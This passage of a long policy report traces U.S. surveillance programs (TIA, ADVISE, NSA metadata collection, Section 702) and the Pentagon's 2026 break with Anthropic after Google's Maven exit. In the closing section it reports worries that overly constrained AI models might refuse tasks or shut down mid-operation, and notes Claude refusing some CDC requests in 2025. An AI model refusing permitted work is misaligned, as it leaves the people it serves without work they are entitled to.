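The ban closed Poindexter's office and ended some of its contracts. It also ended work on a "privacy appliance" that DARPA had agreed to fund for three years at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California.

The appliance was to sit between a government analyst and a private database, such as a company's customer records, and someone outside the government would operate it. The analyst would send a query and get back a result without identifying details. The appliance would block queries that might identify ordinary people, release names only to authorized users, and keep an unalterable record of every search.

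The loss was smaller than it may seem, because PARC's project was unfinished research that no agency could have installed as a safeguard in 2003. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) found few details of how the key techniques would work. Protecting several databases separately does not protect people once someone merges them, so PARC planned another appliance for the combined data. No technique of this kind could control what authorized users did with complete files.

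Still, dropping the PARC project made little sense. Teresa Lunt, who led it, offered to adapt the software for ARDA's own data-mining program. She told CBS News that ARDA refused to enter "any area Congress doesn't want to fund". But ARDA was taking over other parts of TIA at about the same time, with Congress's approval. Congress even said in the intelligence authorization act passed that fall that agencies should develop privacy safeguards alongside the new tools, "not as an afterthought".

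The other privacy project to lose its funding was software that Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had written to hide patients' names in a system that watched health records for signs of a biological attack. Congress had explicitly allowed research on that system to continue, so the ban cannot explain why nobody paid to test the software. Sweeney showed it to several agencies, which "came through with zero dollars". *Congress allowed end of two privacy-protecting research programs* (Sniffen, 2004), another version of the same news report, says that Congress let the Bush administration eliminate the projects. That account makes the administration partly responsible, which is probably correct.

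ARDA also gave up on building audit trails into the network, which would have permanently recorded any abuse. Privacy research resumed only after the office moved to ODNI. In the fall of 2006 the office held workshops with privacy advocates, and by February 2008 IARPA was investing in privacy technology again, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One resulting project aimed to let an agency search an outside database without revealing its query, while assuring the owner that the agency saw only relevant records. Outside auditors would be able to check the queries against privacy rules. IARPA's 2011 research list, summarized in KDnuggets (2012), also included a program on security and privacy. The gap in privacy research lasted about four years, during which the intelligence agencies kept developing the search tools.

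### Should Congress have killed it?

Peter Harsha, who handled government affairs for the Computing Research Association, described an argument about this in April 2004, after a conference on computers and privacy. He later sent the same text to the mailing list discussing Harris's article (Harsha, 2006).

Harsha's association had opposed using anything like TIA until researchers solved its privacy and security problems, but it also opposed stopping the research needed to solve them. In Harsha's view, the people who demanded a halt had "just succeeded in driving the research underground", where outsiders could not question its methods or safeguards. Meanwhile, the privacy work they should have wanted had lost its funding. Harsha noted with frustration that some of them were now asking for more federal privacy research.

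Jim Harper of Privacilla.org, a privacy website, defended the opposite strategy at the conference. According to Harsha, Harper said groups like his try to kill government programs while still small and in research because big programs are too hard to kill. On this view, waiting for a working system before deciding whether to allow it is a mistake, because by then the officials and contractors who depend on it will fight to keep it.

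Harris's documents later confirmed Harsha's account of what happened to the research. The National Research Council similarly concluded that Congress had driven the Defense Department's data mining out of public view and weakened the debate over its limits. Section 8131 still restricted where and against whom agencies could use the tools, so the Council went too far when it added that Congress had freed the work from earlier legal restrictions.

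But Harsha overstates how much the ban caused secret research. ARDA had awarded its $64 million a year before the ban. Even if Congress had left TIA in place, a similar program would have continued in secret alongside the public one.

TIA also probably would not have given the intelligence agencies good safeguards had it survived. DARPA budgeted $3.9 million for privacy protection in 2003, less than 3% of the budget of Poindexter's office. TIA's design did not require agencies that adopted the search tools to adopt the privacy tools too. To get what Harsha wanted, Congress would have had to keep funding the research and also forbid agencies from using the search tools without the protections.

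Harper's side also has some support. The publicly known successors to TIA were much smaller than Poindexter's office and did not last long, and there is no public evidence that anyone completed the combined system. The classified budget may have funded more work. Even so, early cancellation seems to have deprived the effort of money, momentum and its most determined advocate. It is impossible to say how much this mattered, because the pattern searches might have failed anyway.

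Harper's general rule is less convincing. By 2006, the NSA had essentially abandoned Trailblazer, a $1.2 billion program for sorting intercepted communications, after technical trouble. This shows that large programs can end, but not that public objections could have ended Trailblazer.

### ADVISE, a program that did stop

The government had other data-mining projects besides TIA. In Government Executive's *Pentagon panelists want to study entire privacy 'iceberg'* (2003), Gerhard Casper, a member of the Pentagon's privacy panel, said that Congress had cut off the tip of the iceberg and left the rest. One of those other projects is a better test of what happens when a government stops a program early.

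The Department of Homeland Security began ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement) in 2003 with the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. The software was meant to take in a billion pieces of structured data an hour, such as shipping records, and show analysts links they might otherwise have missed. Its aim was close to TIA's, but the Associated Press' *DHS Kills Off Data-Mining Program* (2007) describes a separate development effort and gives no sign that ADVISE inherited TIA's contracts or code.

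Congress ordered an audit, and GAO's *Data Mining* (2007) concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had added security controls to ADVISE, its data-mining tool, without assessing the risks to privacy. The department suspended testing in March 2007. Two internal reviews then found that three pilot projects had used data about real people without the required privacy assessments. The data included the no-fly list, lists of foreign students and more than 3.6 million shipping records. The department said ADVISE was never operational, but its inspector general found that analysts had used the data at least once to produce classified intelligence.

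The department dropped ADVISE in September 2007, after spending $42 million on it, partly because of privacy concerns. Analysts had also found the system slow to use, and Washington Technology's *Data mining program near rock bottom* (2007) reported that the inspector general had warned that the program faced cancellation unless it won more support inside the department.

That lack of support may explain why ADVISE ended while parts of TIA moved elsewhere. Both programs were still experimental and had drawn privacy complaints. But intelligence agencies were already using TIA's network and wanted to keep it, whereas few people at Homeland Security seem to have wanted ADVISE. PARC's privacy appliance also ended because it had no sponsor. In this small sample, having a willing customer mattered more than a program's size or the strength of the objections.

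The capability may have survived even the end of ADVISE. The department said that new commercial products did similar things and cost much less to maintain, but it named no product and did not say whether it had bought one. If it did, the government acquired such a tool despite cancelling its own at the pilot stage.

### Is the data consolidation of 2025 a descendant?

Critics have compared TIA with the second Trump administration's effort to combine federal records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to break down "information silos". Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led, sought access to tax, Social Security, health and federal personnel records. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) describes TIA as an earlier attempt to search many kinds of records across separate databases. Musk's complaint that government databases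 "don't talk to each other" also resembled Poindexter's aim to "break down stove pipes" between databases.

DARPA said it wanted to find terrorists and described in some detail how it would look for them, whereas DOGE cited fraud, waste and inefficiency. Brookings emphasizes this contrast and thinks it reflects badly on DOGE. The administration also used combined data for deportations. In April 2025, for instance, the immigration enforcement agency ICE agreed with the Internal Revenue Service to exchange taxpayers' names and addresses.

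None of this shows that the DOGE consolidation descended from TIA. Showing that would take the kind of evidence that tied Basketball to TIA, such as a contract, a team or a piece of software that passed from one program to the next, and Brookings offers none. The Independent reported that the data company Palantir had a large role in the consolidation, but a shared supplier would link the two programs only if its work for DOGE came from TIA, and the article does not show that it did. The records were not TIA's either, since most had been in the same civilian agencies for decades.

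A better explanation for the resemblance is that the 2003 ban covered one program and left the general rules on government data largely unchanged. The National Research Council pointed out in 2008 that TIA-style searches remained possible because few laws restricted the government's access to business records. The main limit on records that agencies already hold is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids agencies to share personal records without consent but lets them define exempt "routine uses."

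According to Brookings, the government in 2003 appeared to believe that Congress would have to amend the Privacy Act before TIA could do all the data sharing it planned. In 2025 the Trump administration went ahead without an amendment, and by June opponents had filed at least 12 lawsuits alleging violations of the act. Guyana Inquirer's *How Donald Trump launched a new push to amass US government data* describes mixed early results. The Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security data in June, and another federal court paused the agreement between ICE and the tax service in November.

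## Bulk collection of phone and email records by the NSA

The warrantless eavesdropping that President Bush approved in October 2001 was one part of the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind. Under the program, the NSA also collected metadata, the records that describe a communication without giving its content. For a phone call, these are the two numbers, the time and the length. For an email, they include the "to," "from" and "cc" lines and the time it was sent. Between 2004 and 2015, the legal basis for every part of the program changed at least once, but most of the collection continued.

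Bulk collection means taking everyone's records, not just those of particular suspects. The NSA wanted them for tracing contacts, in which an analyst starts with a suspect's number, lists every number connected to it by a call (the first hop), then lists every number connected to those (the second hop). Nobody can know in advance which records an analyst will need, and phone companies eventually delete old ones, so the agency argued for holding them all. If everyone has 100 contacts, two hops reach about 10,000 people and three hops about a million. Government researchers found this method more dependable than the searches for suspicious patterns promised under Total Information Awareness.

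### From a presidential order to courts and statutes

The first shutdown lasted less than four months. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the president's order could not justify the bulk collection of internet metadata, and the NSA stopped it. In July the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on spying inside the United States, approved the same collection under a different law, Section 402 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). That section covers devices that log the numbers a phone dials. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, published by Greenwald and Ackerman (2013), the court's order gave the agency essentially the authority it had lost.

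In 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the court accepted that every American's call records could be relevant.

The eavesdropping had become public in December 2005. In January 2007 the attorney general announced that the president would not renew the program, because the court had approved the surveillance. When a judge later narrowed that approval, the administration went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 of FISA in 2008. *FACT SHEET*, from the conservative campaign group Citizens for Renewing America, describes these laws as codifying the earlier warrantless program.

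Supporters of the new law wanted it to fix a problem with FISA as well as rescue the old program. FISA's drafters had meant to exclude foreigners abroad, as the House Intelligence Committee (2023) explained, but by 2008 many foreign targets were using American email services, which brought their messages under a law written for 1970s technology. Section 702 let the government collect those messages from the companies without a court order for each target, and the court reviewed the general procedures once a year. The new program had more oversight than the president's program and also a wider purpose, since it covered foreign intelligence in general and not only terrorism.

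| What the NSA collected | Authority after the president's order | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Email and other internet metadata, in bulk | Section 402 of FISA, from 2004 | Ended in December 2011, with other sources in place |
| Phone metadata, in bulk | Section 215 of the Patriot Act, from 2006 | Narrowed in 2015; the narrower program stopped in 2019 |
| Content of calls and emails | Court orders and a temporary law in 2007, then Section 702 | Law lapsed in June 2026; collection can run to March 2027 |

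Only the content collection needed new statutes. For the metadata, the government persuaded a secret court to interpret existing laws more broadly, so the public could not have known from reading those laws what they permitted.

### The email program that ended in 2011

In 2009 the government discovered that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules in both metadata programs. The email collection stopped for a time, and the government then asked to restart and expand it. Judge John Bates approved part of the request in 2010, although he found that nearly every record the program had produced contained some data the court had not authorized.

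The NSA closed the program in December 2011, a year and a half before the public learned of it. ODNI's *Newly declassified documents regarding the now discontinued NSA bulk electronic communications metadata* (2014) gives the official explanation. A review ordered by the NSA's director found that the program "was no longer meeting NSA's operational expectations", and the agency purged the data.

That explanation left out what had replaced the program. After The New York Times sued for the inspector general's files, Savage (2015) reported in *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program* that the agency had created a "functional equivalent". Analysts could still study the social links in Americans' email patterns without collecting the records in bulk from American companies, and with less oversight from the surveillance court.

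The inspector general pointed to two other sources. One was data the NSA intercepted abroad, where FISA mostly does not apply. Americans' emails often pass through foreign cables, and in November 2010 the agency dropped an internal rule that kept analysts from tracing contacts through Americans' records in that data. The other was Section 702, which supplied foreign targets' emails in full, including their correspondence with Americans. Both were available more than a year before the NSA closed the program.

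The replacement was probably incomplete. The inspector general wrote that it could meet "certain foreign intelligence requirements", and an email that never left the United States might escape both sources. It is also unclear how much the replacement influenced the decision to close the program. SC Magazine's *NSA shuttered bulk email program in 2011, replaced with similar initiatives* noted that the government had blacked out three other reasons for the closure in the released report. Those reasons may have included the compliance failures.

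Even the deletion of the old records is hard to confirm. emptywheel's blog post *The NSA Said It Ate Its Illegal Domestic Content Homework* (2015) quotes the inspector general's account of trying to check it. One part of the agency had finished deleting its records before the inspectors could watch, so they could only judge whether its procedures were reasonable. For other systems, they compared the data before and after deletion. Although they were cleared officials working inside the agency, they lacked the access and technical resources to search its networks for undisclosed copies, so they depended on the agency's own list of where the records were.

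### The phone program and its narrower replacement

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order for the bulk phone program. A single order to AT&T or Verizon had swept up the full call records of more than 100 million people, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

Two official reviews found little benefit in the program. That December, President Obama's review group concluded that it "was not essential to preventing attacks", in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute. A month later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, said it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Intelligence officials still wanted some version of the program, partly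 because a quick search could show that a foreign suspect had no contacts in the United States.

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 banned bulk collection under Section 215 and also under Section 402, which the NSA had stopped using for that purpose over three years earlier. The act also created a new phone program in which the companies kept the records. To obtain them, the government had to convince the court that it had reasonable suspicion linking a particular number, or a similar identifier, to international terrorism. The companies then handed over the call records of that number and of every number in contact with it, which revealed contacts up to two hops away. Each order could last up to 180 days.

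Collection within two hops still covered a great many people. In 2018 the NSA received more than 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, involving over 19 million phone numbers. New orders that year targeted 11 people or groups, though some of the records may have come from 2017 orders covering 40 targets. POGO calculated an average of at least 484,313 numbers per target, apparently by dividing the phone numbers among the 40 targets from 2017. Dividing them among all 51 targets gives more than 370,000 each. Two hops would produce about that many if every number had been in touch with 600 others. Few people have that many contacts, and POGO suspects that robocalls inflated the total.

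The new design also caused errors. In May 2018 the NSA began deleting every record it had received under the program since 2015, because some phone companies had sent records it had no right to receive and it could not separate them from the rest. More unauthorized records arrived that October. The NSA suspended the program in early 2019. The first public sign came in March, when a congressional aide said on a podcast that the agency had not been using it.

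The Oversight Board's February 2020 report put the program's cost at about $100 million over four years. In that time, the program led to 15 intelligence reports. The FBI already had the information in 13 of them from other sources. One of the remaining two led the FBI to look into a person but take no further action. The other contained new information about a phone number that the authorities already knew, and the FBI opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

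In an August 2019 letter, the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told Congress that the program had been suspended because of its limited intelligence value, its costs and problems with companies' data. He also asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent in case the agency wanted to use it again. Congress instead let it expire in March 2020, leaving the NSA without permission to restart the program.

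### Buying data instead of demanding it

An agency that cannot compel a company to hand over records can sometimes buy similar ones. Federal law generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover data brokers, which buy personal information from apps, advertisers and other companies and resell it. Critics call this gap the data broker loophole.

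The gap became more important in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read the ruling as applying to data it bought. The agency was buying phone location data in bulk, and its staff had searched the U.S. data five times in two and a half years.

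The NSA's director told Senator Ron Wyden in December 2023 that the agency bought records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States. These records show which computers connected and when, but not what they sent. He said the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country, and defended buying the traffic records as useful for protecting military networks from hackers.

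This evidence does not show that the purchases replaced either of the NSA's closed programs. Traffic records do not list who called or emailed whom, and no released file connects the purchases to the programs that ended in 2011 and 2019. Still, the purchases give agencies domestic metadata that neither the USA FREEDOM Act nor the surveillance court controls. In a report declassified in 2023, a panel advising the director of national intelligence warned that commercial data now covered nearly everyone, in detail that agencies could once get only by targeting someone.

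The House voted in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not take up the bill. In November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026

Section 702 outlived both metadata programs, but Congress had to keep extending its expiry date. After two short extensions in the spring of 2026, another attempt failed, and the law expired on June 12. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributed the failure to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, which turned Democrats against renewal.

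Collection continued the next day under a clause Congress had written for this situation. Any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect" until its expiry date, according to the clause as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approves the program's procedures for a year at a time and last did so in March. The order is secret, but lawmakers and their aides described it, and Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) confirmed it with three unnamed people. The NSA can therefore keep collecting until March 17, 2027, nine months after the statute ended.

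Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, did not trust the clause. He told News From The States that he expected "high-stakes litigation" and saw a real possibility that some collection would stop, because companies might refuse to cooperate without a law behind the demands.

The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) makes a stronger case for the opposing view. Yahoo refused in this way in 2008, in the gap between the temporary law and Section 702, and the surveillance court ordered it to comply. Congress later strengthened the clause. A company that refuses now risks fines of $250,000 a day or more, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits. Demand Progress (2026), another group seeking reform, pointed out that the Justice Department told Congress during the 2024 renewal fight that approvals would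 ordinarily outlast the statute. According to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), even the people who worried about challenges mostly expected them to fail.

Six days before the lapse, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the intelligence committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged the administration to list the targets it might lose, find other ways to spy on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could expand interception abroad, but it would be a poor substitute inside the United States. There, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so one order a year for each would require about 960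 rulings a day.

In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That figure does not show how much of the information the agencies could have learned another way.

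Critics object mainly to how the data is handled after collection. The targets are foreigners abroad, but their conversations with Americans go into the same databases, and the FBI can search those for an American's name without a warrant. The bureau reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The Daily Herald noted that the second number may be too low, because the court had found a problem with a filter used in searches. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU said in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) that "the intelligence agencies find workarounds" and the public only learns of them afterward. *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the expiry, although it had not stopped any collection at that point.

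Congress had still not restored Section 702 by early December. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, explained the timing by saying that by early 2027 "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that reform had never felt so close. The lapse has given critics bargaining power, which will grow as March approaches.

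### Why the narrower phone program stopped

The phone program's compliance problems and cost mattered because it produced too little intelligence to be worth fixing. Other programs with compliance problems survived or were replaced. The court let the NSA restart the email program after serious violations, and Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 despite years of improper FBI searches. The phone program's cost, about $25 million a year, was also small for agencies that spend tens of billions.

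The NSA could still map Americans' email contacts on a large scale using its other sources, so that capability survived the email metadata program. The alternative to the phone metadata program was narrower. The FBI could get most of the useful information through ordinary demands for particular suspects' records, which met the needs of investigations but did not preserve the ability to collect millions of people's call records. People were also moving from calls and texts to messaging apps, which phone companies' records do not cover.

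The agency's own view of a program's usefulness is therefore the best explanation. Outside reviewers had dismissed the bulk phone program by early 2014, yet officials fought for a successor and got one. By contrast, the Oversight Board's staff reported in 2026 that Section 702 "remains one of the country's most valuable tools" for foreign intelligence, as quoted in the Daily Herald. The agencies have strong reason to look for a substitute if Congress lets it lapse.

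Congress also helped end the phone program. The USA FREEDOM Act left the records with the phone companies, so the NSA had to rely on data that the companies had created for billing. This led to errors, and the NSA had to delete three years of records. The program was already of doubtful value, and now it was also troublesome to run. If Congress had left the bulk program alone, the NSA might have kept it for years out of caution, since collecting everything was simpler.

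The evidence that the phone capability ended is good but incomplete. The agency suspended the program on its own initiative, the legal authority for it expired, and no replacement has become public in the seven years since. But a replacement could exist in secret, as the email program's did for four years until a newspaper's lawsuit revealed it.

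## Military AI after a supplier leaves: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

A company can cancel its part in a program that the government wants to continue. Google did this in 2018, when it chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video with AI. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use them without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both times the Pentagon kept its money, data and legal authority, and needed only a new supplier.

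### Project Maven and the Google protest

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 because its aircraft filmed far more than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, some drones recorded around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. Maven's software was meant to detect, label and track people and objects in the video, leaving analysts to check the labels.

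Google supplied some of the technology. After its staff learned of this in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to pull out and to promise never to build technology for war. Managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with such tasks. About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year.

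Little changed at the Pentagon. It still had the budget, the video and its own Maven team under Marine colonel Drew Cukor, and no new law restricted the team's work. The data company Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been Maven's main industry partner since.

### How Maven grew without Google

The letter's signers were right about how the software would be used. Maven's best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. A user can select a target that the AI has found and compare the available forces by distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

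Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that a five-year contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands. The contract was worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). By then the system had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users in 2026, but only by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

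By March 2026, every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations by region or task) was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of September, which would give it formal approval and more stable funding through a place in the Pentagon's budget. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) described a further commitment to Palantir in August, though the company also does other work for the military. Other governments are buying the system too, including Poland, which signed a contract in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to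 power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

The system has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS credits it with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. These figures measure speed and volume, not how often the military chose the wrong target.

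Google's exit therefore did not stop Maven, and there is no public evidence that it caused a serious delay. The people who ran the program also stayed in the field. Cameron Stanley, who led Maven in the Pentagon's intelligence office for part of the period from 2021 to 2024, is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and responsible for the Maven Smart System.

### Google's weapons principles

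In June 2018, a week after announcing that it would leave Maven, Google published AI principles. They included a list of work it would not do, such as weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

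Google removed its list of prohibited AI work in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons or any other category of work.

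Google's ban on weapons work lasted six years and eight months. The company had written it alone and could withdraw it without anyone's consent. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for "lawful operational use" of their AI.

### Anthropic's two limits

By 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than it ever had on Google. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, on classified networks. Its model, Claude, supplied the language functions of the Maven Smart System. Such models can answer analysts' questions in plain language, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of the gains from image recognition. News reports said the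 military used Claude in the Iran war and in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Many details of the contract are public because Anthropic sued, and they appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms of use for Claude allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

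In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Under a promise to obey the law, agencies could, for example, use AI to analyze the personal data they already buy from brokers.

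Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in either of the prohibited uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide which uses were allowed. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Commanders had good reason to reject that arrangement, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use.

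On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. His threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

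Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism.

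The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. Lin also pointed to the government's conduct after Hegseth signed the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

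By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

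Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic would or could tamper with Claude, and the evidence strongly suggests that it could not once a model was in place. The appeals court also considered whether Claude's built-in restrictions might make it unreliable, since a model's training can cause it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon had a version made for national security work and could test each model before using it. That reduces the risk, although no test can cover every situation in a war.

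| Government measure | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law | San Francisco court struck it down in August | Not in force |
| Designation under the 2018 supply chain security law | Washington appeals court upheld it in September | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | San Francisco court blocked it | Not in force |
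| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | San Francisco court blocked it | Not in force |

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon did not comment on the petition, but Parnell had said that the September ruling "completely validates" its position. The full court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

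The lawsuits concern how far the government may punish a company that refuses its terms. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### Replacing Claude

In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but none could take over immediately. Michael later said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that installing models on classified systems took a lot of work. On March 5, officials ordered Claude removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by the start of September.

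OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Generals were soon calling small AI companies too, according to Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was poised to finish the move by that month.

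The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, according to a BBC report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Korean article says this was about two months late, but the 180-day order and the date of the BBC report suggest it was little more than one month late. Replacing the supplier therefore took about seven months, even though Claude was built into many systems. It is not publicly clear which model has replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System.

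Other parts of the government were less eager to leave Anthropic. In April, while Lin's first order was in effect, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos.

### What each refusal changed

As far as outsiders can tell, neither refusal left the Pentagon without a capability for any period. Google let its contract run out, which gave the Pentagon months to prepare. Claude remained available during the phase-out, including for the war with Iran. Anthropic's refusal did force the Pentagon to spend months replacing Claude, which may have delayed other projects.

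The financial cost was much higher for Anthropic than for Google. Google lost a small contract and later won far larger ones. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. The Pentagon's costs are not public.

The effect on quality is also uncertain. Michael said in March that the leading models had different strengths and mentioned coding as one of Claude's. The Pentagon may have lost performance on some tasks, but it gained a choice of models and no longer depends on one company.

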